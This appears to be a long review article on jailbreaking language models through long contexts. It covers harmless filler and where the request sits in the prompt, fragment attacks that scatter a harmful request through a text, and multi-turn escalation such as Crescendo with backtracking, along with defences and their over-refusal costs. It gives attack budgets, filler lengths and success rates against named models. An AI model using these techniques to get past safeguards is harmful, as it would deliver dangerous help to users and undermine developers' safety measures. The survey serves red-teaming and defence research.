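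Shah and colleagues placed a harmful request at different positions in a 20,000-token prompt. As the request moved from the beginning to the end, the attack steadily succeeded less often on Llama-3.1-8B, and the model refused more often. Qwen2.5-7B was also easiest to attack when the request came first. When the request was near the middle, Qwen refused least often but also gave the fewest harmful answers. It had probably missed the request, which resembles the "lost in the middle" effect.

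The team found the same advantage for early requests in a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o. The rest of the agent's prompt contained the current page, its past actions and a list of things it could do. Across several kinds of attack, the agent did the harmful task more often when its goal came before this material than when it came after.

Shah's team recommends that services place the user's request after any long documents. Developers can do this when their own software assembles the prompt, and the change may not reduce usefulness, since the agents that Hadeliya and colleagues tested also worked better with the task after the padding. However, putting the request last doesn't stop every attack. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* put the request last in every test, and its combination of jailbreak and filler still worked.

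The subject of the filler also seemed to matter. On Llama-3.1-8B, passages related to the request weakened refusal far more than random web-page code, but the fillers also differed in form, since one was prose and the other code. In Hadeliya's agent tests, which separate subject from form a little better, GPT-4.1-nano completed most of the harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, somewhat fewer with related articles, fewer again with random tokens, and fewest with descriptions of other tasks. Coherent prose may therefore matter more than a shared subject, at least for keeping the model able to complete tasks. Settling this for refusal would require comparing related and unrelated prose on the models that Shah's team attacked.

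### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker with a fixed budget can send a short request many times and keep the one answer that works. Shah and colleagues asked whether the same tokens would be better spent on fewer, longer prompts. If the budget is B tokens, the filler takes L and the request itself takes about 100, the attacker can afford

N = B / (100 + L)

attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of them works is

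1 − (1 − p)^N

With 50,000 tokens, an attacker can make 500 attempts without filler, or about five with 10,000 tokens of filler each. Suppose the filler raises each attempt's chance of producing a harmful answer from 0.1% to 20%. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer is then 39% with the 500 short attempts and 67% with the five long ones. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a few long prompts can be more likely to succeed than hundreds of short ones.

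The team calculated from measured success rates for each request that some filler was better than none at every budget it tried. The best filler length was about 1,000 tokens for a budget of 10,000 and about 10,000 tokens for a budget of 50,000. The calculation left out the work of writing the filler, which an attacker can reuse or take from public text.

A weakness in the method probably exaggerates the advantage. The team estimated each p from 100 runs. A request that works once in 200 attempts on average has a 61% chance of never working in 100 runs, and the calculation would then put its chance of success at zero. Yet 500 attempts would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. This error matters most for short prompts, because their budgets allow the most attempts. The finding is still a good reason for red teams to try long prompts, but it doesn't justify no longer repeating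 short ones.

### Three explanations that only partly fit

The simplest explanation is that the harmless text dilutes the harmful request. As the request's share of the model's attention shrinks, the internal signal that leads to refusal may weaken. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) calls this "refusal dilution". In the attack it describes, the filler is the model's own reasoning about a long, harmless puzzle. According to the paper, harmful words strengthen the refusal signal, harmless words weaken it, and after a long enough chain of reasoning, the harmful words receive only a tiny share of the model's attention.

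*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a detector that averages a harm score over the whole prompt. Adding harmless sentences diluted the score of harmful prompts from 7.86 to −3.8, below the detector's threshold. The drop has a limit, because the average eventually settles near the filler's score. Ordinary harmless prompts scored much lower, about −24, so a lower threshold would still have caught the diluted prompts. A second detector gave more weight to the most harmful parts, and its score stayed nearly the same with up to 256 added sentences. Dilution therefore depends on how a system combines information from the prompt, and a system that learns to focus on the harmful part can avoid it.

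The experiments also contradict two predictions of dilution in its simplest form: that more filler always helps the attacker, and that the kind of filler does not matter. Shah's team suggests that random code had little effect because the model barely attended to it, while related passages drew attention away from the request. This fits the attention-share formula, in which a filler token that scores 2 points higher counts about 7 times as much. But dilution does not explain why the same amount of filler works better after the request than before it.

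Position may explain that. Chat systems add a few markers after the user's text to show that the turn has ended. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models depend on these markers to refuse. Removing them cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% and Llama-2-7B's from 100% to 85%. At the last word of a request, the models' internal states grouped prompts by harmfulness, but at the closing markers they grouped them by whether the model would refuse.

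If refusal forms at the closing markers, a model should be more likely to refuse a request just before them than one 20,000 tokens earlier. The result could also explain how a model can understand and obey a distant request without refusing it, since recognising harm and deciding to refuse seem to be partly separate. The experiments used only short prompts, though, so the effect of distance is a guess.

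Shah's paper suggests two different explanations for the effect of a request's position. One is that an early request works because the model pays more attention to it. The other is that models give more weight to nearby text, which would make an early request harder to notice. Hadeliya's results favour the second explanation for long agent tasks, because agents did worse when the task description was far back in the context. At 20,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B may still have been able to follow a harmful request that it no longer refused, whereas at 200,000 tokens an agent may also lose track of the request itself.

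A third explanation is that long prompts are unlike the examples used in safety training, where a refusal usually comes straight after a short harmful request. This fits the erratic results better than the other two explanations, because there is no reason to expect models to change in the same direction when each developer trained its model differently and none trained it much on such prompts. A comparison in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* suggests that training plays a part. The version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not been trained to follow instructions was easier to attack with harmful examples than with harmless ones. Further training made the model better at resisting attacks that used harmful examples but worse at resisting those that used harmless ones.

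This explanation could fit almost any result. But unlike the others, it predicts that training on long examples should help even if the model's attention mechanism stays the same.

### Filler on newer models

Most of the models in the three studies are now old or small. The closest thing to a replication on stronger models is a control test in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026). The team inserted a complete harmful request into a long text, then asked the model in neutral words to bring the information together. They tested 100 requests on 15 models, with no added text and at lengths of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

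Without the added text, every model responded safely to all 100 requests. At 64,000 tokens, the average rate of safe responses was still 95%. GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% throughout, and Gemini 3 Pro fell only to 96%. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 72% at 16,000 tokens and 55% at 64,000, accounting for more than half of the total drop.

These results suggest that the best models are not generally vulnerable to filler alone, but that an individual model can still be seriously vulnerable. Two models from the same developer and generation behaved quite differently, so a red team cannot assume that a result for one model holds for others in the same family.

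The scoring was lenient because an answer counted as unsafe only if a judge rated it 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. A "safe" answer might therefore be a refusal, a partly harmful answer or a summary that ignored the request. The requests came from AdvBench, an older public collection that developers may know well. The test also placed each request inside a document, whereas in Shah's attack the user makes the request directly.

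Subtler filler may work better against strong models. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) reports that an attack using academic text on a related subject as context had an average success rate of 99% across seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 series. The academic text changes how legitimate the request looks as well as lengthening the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of length alone. No public test of the frontier models of late 2026 seems to vary only the amount of harmless filler.

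### Training on long safety examples

If safety training fails on long prompts because its examples are short, developers can add longer ones. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training set of 17,000 examples averaging about 41,000 tokens. (A benchmark by Lu and colleagues has the same name.) Each example pairs a long text and a question with a safe answer. In some, the text is harmless and only the question is harmful or misleading, which is close to a filler attack. In others, part or all of the text is harmful.

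The team fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on examples of up to 32,000 tokens, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about long texts. The wrong options included misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant information, and noticing the danger but answering unsafely. After training, Llama-3.1-8B chose the safe answer 51% of the time, up from 43%, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51% to 67%. On questions where only the query was harmful, Qwen's score rose from 36% to 62%. The models' average scores on tests of general ability did not fall.

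To test how much the length of the examples mattered, Huang and colleagues made a second training set with the same questions and answers but without the long texts. They mixed each set with ordinary long-context training data.

| Model | Before training | Short safety examples | Long safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4% | 59.1% | 63.7% |

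The long examples worked better, which supports the idea that distance from the training data is part of the problem. But the short versions produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement. Two widely used sets of short safety data, mixed with the same long-context data, added about 3 percentage points at most. The choice of questions therefore seems to have mattered more than their length, perhaps because half of the test's ten tasks also appeared in the training set.

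Choosing a safe answer from a list is easier than writing one, and the team did not test its models against filler attacks like Shah's. Both teams used Llama-3.1-8B, so it would be fairly simple to test whether the tuned version resists the attack that raised the success rate against the original from 23.7% to 58.8%. A developer would also need to check that the training does not make the model refuse honest questions about long documents.

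In some models, the benefit extended to texts longer than those used in training. On texts of 128,000 tokens, four times the longest training example, Qwen2.5-7B kept its full gain of about 15 percentage points, while Llama-3.1-8B's gain shrank to 1.4 points, from about 7 at 32,000 tokens. Most of the improvement in these two models came within the first 400 training steps, or about 3,200 examples, so training on much longer texts would probably be practical.

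## Attacks that scatter a harmful request across the context

In a *fragment attack*, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces, scatters them through a long text and ends with a neutral question about that text. Unlike in a filler attack, the complete request appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has nothing to refuse until it has found the pieces and put them together.

The best evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who used complete requests in long texts as a control for this attack. At 64,000 tokens, models responded safely to 95% of the complete requests but to only about 42% of the same requests when they were split up and scattered through the text.

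### Retrieve, combine, judge

Call the harmful request h. The attacker writes fragments f₁ to fₙ, none of which states h, and places them in a long text. The model can then work out a goal

ĥ = C(f₁, …, fₙ)

where C stands for whatever reasoning the pieces require and ĥ should mean the same as h. Answering takes three steps. The model has to retrieve the fragments, combine them, and judge whether it should help with the result. The attack succeeds only if the model manages the first two steps and fails the third, so better reading and reasoning can make a model easier to attack.

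*When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) uses the term *implicit risk* for harm that a reader has to infer from context, as opposed to explicit risk, which shows in the wording. Standard collections such as HarmBench mostly test explicit risk.

Splitting a harmful request into parts is an older idea than scattering it through a long text. DrAttack, a 2024 method that Fu's team cites, broke a harmful prompt into grammatical parts and used examples to get the model to reassemble it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies splitting to agents. It turns 253 harmful tasks into series of subtasks, six on average, and uses three safety classifiers to check that each subtask looks harmless on its own. A monitor that reads one message at a time can catch only what *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls direct harm, where a single message is enough to carry out the harmful goal.

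In Fu's test, all the pieces arrive in one input, so the model has everything it needs to recognise the goal.

### Four versions of the same request

Fu's team tested four versions of each of its 100 AdvBench requests, including the complete request from the control. It presented each version alone, then hid it at random positions in text from books. This gave 1,200 prompts, all ending in the same neutral question. The table shows the average share of responses that counted as safe across the 15 models.

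| Version | Pieces | What the model has to work out | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | 1 | Nothing, since the request is complete | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Simple combination | 2 | How two complementary pieces fit together | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Chain | 3 | A sequence in which each piece builds on the one before | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Deduction | 4 | An unstated idea that connects the pieces | 52% | 40% | 40% |

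One language model wrote the fragments, and another checked all 300 sets. It found that no fragment contained a whole request and that in 295 sets the fragments together implied the original goal. Dropping the other five sets changed the results for two models by at most about two percentage points. However, 161 of the 300 sets had at least one fragment that hinted at harm, so even a classifier that inspects each fragment separately might have flagged those sets.

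### Splitting does more than length

Splitting the request reduces safety more than adding text around the pieces does. Averaged over the three split versions, the share of safe responses falls by about 44 percentage points when the request is split, and by another 14 when the pieces are placed in 64,000 tokens of text. Nearly all of the second drop occurs by 16,000 tokens. Responses to explicit requests also become slightly less safe as the context grows, so the gap between explicit and split requests widens by only about 8 points. A red team could therefore find much of this weakness with prompts of a few sentences.

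The effect of length also varies widely between models. OpenAI's two open models account for almost half of the net fall. GPT-oss-120b went from 91% safe on split requests to 40%, and GPT-oss-20b from 89% to 48%. Without these two, the average drop is about 9 points. GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 78% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75% to 71%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had stayed at 96% on explicit requests, fell from 35% to 15% on split ones.

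Some models improved. Qwen3-next's share of safe responses on deduction rose from 29% with no added text to 64% at 64,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's share rose from 8% to 22% across the split versions.

The three split versions differ in both the number of pieces and how the pieces connect, so the small differences between them are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning depth. The gap between explicit and split requests is much better supported. It appeared again when the team ran all 520 AdvBench requests on three models, and when a different model wrote the fragments. It also appeared on HarmBench, though its size depends a lot on the requests. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses to about 70% of split HarmBench requests, compared with 40% of split AdvBench requests.

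### What counts as safe

Fu's team often describes its results in terms of refusal, but its main measure, the *Safety Ratio*, counts a response as unsafe only if the judge gives it the top score of 5. This is the same lenient scoring used for the control. A response with clearly prohibited content that does not directly fulfil the request scores 4 and counts as safe. A confused answer from a model that found only half of the pieces also counts as safe.

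This makes the rises hard to interpret. Qwen3-next may have become better at refusing in long texts, or it may have stopped working out what the fragments meant. The second explanation is most plausible for the Deduction version, because that version is the hardest for the model.

Scoring understanding and refusal separately would show how much of Qwen3-next's 64% was real caution. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), which tests models that read images, judges whether a response showed awareness of the hazard and, separately, whether it withheld help. It labels a refusal that shows no such awareness a "blind refusal" and does not count it towards the model's safety score. The multiple-choice test by Huang and colleagues also separates understanding from refusal.

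The low scores are more trustworthy than the high ones. A 5 requires the model to have fulfilled the request, but the judge saw only the original request and the response, not the fragments, so it couldn't tell how much of a harmful answer the attacker had already supplied. Someone who can describe a goal in pieces already knows something about it, so a 5 doesn't show that the attacker learned much from the response.

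The judge was Gemini-2.0-flash-lite, which had also written the fragments. Two other models agreed with its scores about 96% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was above 0.92 for every pair of judges. The scores are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one judge. Three language models can still make the same mistakes, especially on partly harmful answers, and the team did not compare their scores with human ratings.

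### Did the models find the pieces?

To check whether models could reconstruct split goals, Fu's team split harmless goals in the same ways. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed 95% to 100% of these split goals at every length. On harmful deduction at 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b responded safely only 40% of the time, although it reconstructed all of the harmless goals.

The team takes this as evidence that poor retrieval does not explain the safety gap. The scoring already implies this. A model that misses the pieces cannot fulfil the request, and its failure counts as safe, so poor retrieval would raise the Safety Ratio. The control is more useful for interpreting the safe responses. In these three models, most of them probably came from caution rather than a failure to find the pieces. The control did not include Qwen3-next and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models for which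 this matters most.

In the control, GPT-oss-20b recovered a complete harmless request only 75% of the time at 64,000 tokens, less often than it reconstructed one from pieces. If it overlooked complete harmful requests as often, some of its 99% safety on explicit requests came from missing them, and the true safety gap between explicit and scattered requests is smaller than measured. The 75% is a rough figure, though, because the accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests only about 20 cases per condition.

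GPT-oss-120b was about equally safe whether the fragments were near the start, in the middle or near the end of the text, with no sign of the "lost in the middle" effect. Spacing mattered more for this model. It gave safe responses 86% of the time on average when the fragments were adjacent, but 68% when they were spread throughout the text. Grouping them within a quarter of the text was no better than spreading them throughout. Perhaps the larger model detects the harmful request only when the fragments are side by side. For GPT-oss-20b, the figures were 74% for adjacent fragments and 72% for spread ones, so the effect of spacing may not be general.

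### Defences and what they cost

Fu's team tested two kinds of safety training, SafePATH and STAR-1, on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Both are designed for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The last column shows how often each version refused harmless questions from XSTest, which tests for excessive caution.

| Model | Safe on explicit requests | Safe on split requests | Refused harmless questions |
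|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72% | 34% | 1.6% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82% | 41.2% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |

The two methods would both get perfect scores on a test that used only explicit requests. SafePATH did much better on split requests, but the model using it also refused four in ten harmless questions, which would make it useless for most customers. Some of SafePATH's gain may come from this general reluctance to answer.

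Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found a similar trade-off with STAR-1 on other prompts. On Qwen3-8B, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 41% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 46%. On GPT-OSS-20B, it had the opposite effect, raising compliance with harmful requests from about 27% to 72%. Developers can't assume safety training that helped one model will help another.

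A much simpler defence did better in Fu's test. The team added a system prompt (the developer's standing instruction) that asked the model to consider whether the combined information could be harmful.

| Model | Safe on split requests, before and after | Refused harmless but sensitive questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
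| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

GPT-4.1 became far safer without refusing more harmless questions. It seems that it could already recognise many of the harmful goals but didn't check for them until the prompt included an instruction to do so. The two tables use different sets of harmless questions, so their results on those questions are not directly comparable. The attack was also fixed in advance, and the team did not test whether someone who knew about the instruction could find a way around it.

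Another option, which Fu's team mentions but did not try, is a detector that works out what the user is trying to do. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes safety classifiers that state the user's goal before they label a prompt. To catch a fragment attack, such a classifier would have to read the whole context and do much of the same reasoning as the main model, which could take a lot of compute.

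### When longer reasoning helps

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, working that comes before the answer, and developers can often set how much effort the model puts into it. More effort helped in Fu's test. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 12% of split requests at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no added text, the share rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium, and barely changed at high.

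The traces of GPT-oss-20b suggest why. The table shows what happened on split requests at 16,000 tokens.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Did not recognise the harm | Gave a warning but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 73% | 20% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13% | 10% |

At low reasoning effort, the model usually assembled the pieces and answered without noting that the result was harmful. With more reasoning, it identified the harm far more often. The team says this is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the improvement from the system prompt, which also directed the model's attention to the combined goal.

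Other experiments found the opposite. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, the open model s1-32B complied with 27% of explicit harmful requests when researchers cut its reasoning very short, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason longer. In another model, Qwen3-14B, the internal refusal signal weakened as the reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens.

One obvious difference is what the model reasons about. In Fu's test, it reasons about the fragments, so each further step gives it another chance to recognize the harmful request they form. In the hijacking attack, it spends most of its reasoning on a harmless puzzle. The amount of reasoning differs too. At about four characters per token, GPT-oss-20b's "high" effort came to roughly 1,000 tokens, which is where the Qwen3-14B measurements begin. Both results could be true of the same model, with refusal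 improving over the first thousand tokens and weakening over the next forty thousand, but nobody has tested fragment attacks across that range.

The s1-32B result does not isolate the effect of length very well, because a prompt that pushes for thorough step-by-step work may also push for a full answer. In the hijacking experiments that changed GPT-5-mini's effort setting instead, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. With 50 requests, those rates differ by only two to four successes.

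### Noticing harm and acting on it

Longer reasoning may also have opposite effects on explicit and split requests, because models fail at different steps on each. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. In nearly 80% of the unsafe responses it analysed, the model first identified the harm and then reasoned its way to answering anyway, most often by deciding that a warning would be enough. Fu's team borrowed the paper's categories and found that, on split requests at low effort, the model never recognised the harm in about 78% of the unsafe responses.

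Extra reasoning can fix a model's failure to detect a harmful request, but it is less likely to help once the model has detected it, and may lead the model to produce a justification for complying. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports an extreme case in which training on harmless reasoning problems raised models' compliance with harmful requests from under 5% to between 60% and 95%, although the models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked. One of these models was s1.1, a later version of the s1-32B model in the hijacking test, so s1-32B may be unusually prone to complying with requests it can classify as unsafe.

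Measurements inside models also show that a model can recognize a harmful request and still not refuse it. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a model's internal state marked 62 of 200 harmful prompts as dangerous partway through its layers, yet the model still gave harmful answers to them. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in many poorly aligned reasoning models, the tendency to refuse stayed strong throughout the reasoning but dropped sharply just before the answer.

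Fu's results suggest the same problem. At low reasoning effort, about a fifth of GPT-oss-20b's unsafe responses included a warning. At high effort, more than two-fifths did, because more reasoning had removed most of the unsafe responses without one. Past some point, training a model to notice scattered harm will help less than training it to act on what it notices.

### The choice of models

Fu's team varied reasoning effort only on the two GPT-OSS models, which may not be typical. Ri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in four open models. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B refused more often, but Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied more often. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Since GPT-OSS-20B also refused more harmless prompts, part of the improvement Fu's team found could be a general shift towards refusing. Fu's team measured over-refusal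 for its defences but not for its effort settings, so it's hard to say how large that part is.

Ri and colleagues also doubt that reasoning has much effect on whether a model refuses. They could predict refusal from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and answers equally. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning trace. This seems to conflict with the rise in the share of safe responses from 7% to 76% as reasoning increases. But the prompts in their study did not hide a goal in scattered pieces. A model may settle on its response to a plain request while reading it, but still need reasoning to work out the goal of a request that has been split up.

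There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning helps maintain its refusals even for ordinary requests. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, altered the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B to turn refusals into compliance. This worked in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning and in 70% when they removed it.

### Clear rules and visible reasoning

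The benefit of reasoning may also depend on how clear the rule is. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning. On tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as solving a sum while ignoring instructions in a marked passage, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero. On requests for harmful help, attackers could still find wordings that did not clearly break the policy, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them. Fragment attacks may fall between these two cases, because they hide the request, but the original AdvBench request is usually plainly harmful once the model has assembled it.

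*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for 12 open models with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With larger budgets, the models ignored more injected instructions. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of them at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. But the models' rate of refusing harmful requests stayed roughly flat.

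When Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning traces instead of the final answers, safety on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the budget grew. A longer trace has more places for harmful content to appear, even if the model refuses at the end. In a fragment attack, the model also puts the pieces together in the trace. A service that shows users the full reasoning could therefore reveal the assembled answer even when the final response is a refusal, and Fu's judge, which scored the response, would not necessarily catch it.

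## Attacks that build up over many turns of conversation

A *multi-turn attack* takes place over several messages in one conversation. Like a fragment attack, it avoids stating the harmful goal all at once, but the model answers each message before the next one arrives. The earlier messages and answers change the context of the final request, and the attacker can try something different after each refusal.

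Multi-turn attacks often have higher success rates than single prompts, sometimes by a wide margin. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the conversation rather than the extra tries. Many of these attacks also use conversations too short to count as long contexts.

### How a conversation changes a request

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn attack. The attacker opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then asks for a little more each time. The attacker's messages hardly mention the goal because they refer to what the model has just written. For example, a request to change the tone of the last answer looks harmless without that answer, so a filter that reads only the user's messages may miss the attack. The paper compares this gradual escalation to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which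 people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

The model's earlier answers also act as a precedent. They are real examples of compliance, unlike the ones an attacker invents for a many-shot attack. Their content probably matters more than their number, since a Crescendo conversation contains only a handful and five invented examples had no effect on Claude 2.0. Each answer already contains part of the material for the next, so the final step is small.

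After a refusal, the attacker can give a new reason for the request or ask for less. Automated attackers can also *backtrack*, which means deleting the refused exchange and trying another message from the same point. The model then has no record that it has already declined. *PsychoPass* (2026) allowed its Crescendo attacker eight turns and two backtracks.

Some defences that work on single prompts do much worse against multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a model trained with *circuit breakers*, which disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time. But the attacker had up to ten turns and ten backtracks. If that meant 20 independent tries, a success rate of about 4% per try would have been enough to reach 54%.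 The team also found that its automated judges' verdicts did not always match its definition of success.

### The fading of the first instructions

The system prompt comes at the start of the context, and its rules lose influence as the conversation grows. One likely reason is that the model divides its attention among more tokens. If it spread its attention evenly over t tokens, the system prompt's share would shrink in proportion to 1/t.

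*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) attributes *instruction drift*, the tendency of models to stop following their first instructions, to this 1/t decline. When the researchers increased the attention on the instruction, the model followed it better but also began to echo it in its answers. A constant increase worked as well as one that grew with the context, which suggests that the improvement came from the extra attention rather than from the particular correction for length.

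Real models do not spread their attention evenly, however. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked the share of LLaMA2-7B's attention that went to the system prompt. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote an answer, then dropped from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly, the share would have fallen steadily with every token. So in that model, the change of speaker seems to matter as well as the amount of text. LLaMA2-7B is a small model from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

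The models' behaviour also changes during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds. It also cites a 2026 study in which several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations got longer. *Rhea* (2025) found a rapid decline over successive turns in standard models.

This mostly threatens rules that exist only as text in the context. Refusal training changes the model's weights, which stay the same however long the conversation runs. A customer-service assistant with instructions to discuss only billing might drift into other subjects and still refuse to help with a weapon. But developers also put safety rules in system prompts, and one such instruction helped GPT-4.1 against fragment attacks. The test of that instruction included no long conversations, so it doesn't show whether the instruction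 would still work after 50 turns.

### Fifteen models under both kinds of attack

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from Cisco, is the largest recent comparison of single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models, or 30,090 in total, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% in conversations.

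Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject. In its blog post about the study, the company concludes that protection has to move outside the model and says the findings will inform its own product, Cisco AI Defense.

The table shows nine of the models. The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from SC Media's coverage of the study. The last column is an estimate, calculated from the single-turn rate, of how often at least one of five independent tries would succeed.

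| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 75% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 88% |
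| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | 99% |

The two tests rank the models very differently. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast (without reasoning) are almost equal on single prompts, but in conversation Nova has the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest. The other two Nova models also did much better in conversation. A buyer could not predict this from single-turn scores alone.

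The Nova results may reflect the types of attack used more than the number of turns. Many of the single prompts used fixed templates, such as impersonation or paraphrase, while the multi-turn attacks used strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation, and covered different subjects. A model that resisted the strategies better than the templates would appear to become safer in conversation. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal. They also tested base models, without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might have.

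Success rates varied far more between models than between strategies. Crescendo had the lowest average success rate of the five main strategies, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

When Conley and Chang turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, its multi-turn rate halved, while its single-turn rate fell by less than a third. This fits the finding that more reasoning helped GPT-OSS models recognise a goal spread over several pieces, although a single model is weak evidence for a general rule.

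### Conversation or extra tries

The last column of the table uses the formula from the calculation of filler budgets, with five tries and the single-turn rate as p:

1 − (1 − p)^5

The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning almost exactly match the measured multi-turn rates, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are close. The measured rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 are higher than estimated, with GPT-5.4's nearly twice its estimate. GPT-5.4's success rate rose ninefold, whereas five tries can raise a success rate at most fivefold.

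The estimates are upper limits on what plain repetition could achieve, because real tries aren't independent. Suppose single prompts succeed 20% of the time on average. If every harmful request has the same 20% chance, at least one of five tries succeeds 67% of the time. If a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do, five tries produce a success only 20% of the time. Real requests fall between these extremes. Repeating a request within one conversation may help even less, because earlier refusals give the model a precedent for refusing again unless the attacker deletes them from the context.

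So the close match for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't prove that repetition explains its whole increase. Repetition alone would probably have produced less than 17%, and the conversation may account for the rest. But the calculation does show that a rise from 3.6% to 16.2% is not, by itself, evidence that conversation weakens the model.

A more basic problem is that the number five may be wrong. Conley and Chang report about 4.8 "attacks" per conversation and calculate success rates per attack, but it is unclear whether an attack is one message or a whole attempt. If it is one message, the published rates are already per message, and repetition explains none of the rise. If it is a whole attempt, it is uncertain how many messages it contains. The 4.8 might also be the number of strategies tried on each goal, since there were five main strategies and most categories had five attacks per model.

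The conclusion depends on the number of tries. Ten independent tries would raise the attack success rate to about 24% for GPT-5.4, and seven would raise it to about 75% for Gemini 3 Pro, so repetition could in principle explain both results. The success rate after each message would help settle whether it does.

*AutoAdv* (2025), a study of another attack, has the same weakness. It reports that the attack succeeds 35% of the time in a single turn and 86% over five, and presents the increase as evidence that long interactions weaken a model's defences. But five independent tries at 35% would succeed about 88% of the time, so repeated tries alone could explain the increase.

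### The same attack as one message or several

A cleaner test keeps the content of an attack the same and changes only whether it is delivered in one turn or several. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) did this with the models of its time. Multi-turn versions succeeded slightly more often than single-turn versions, at 24.1% compared with 21.0%.

But the two forms often succeeded with different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single prompt. On GPT-3.5, no attack worked only as a conversation, but a third of the successful ones worked only as a single prompt. A red team that used just one form would have missed failures in at least one of these models, even though the averages were nearly equal.

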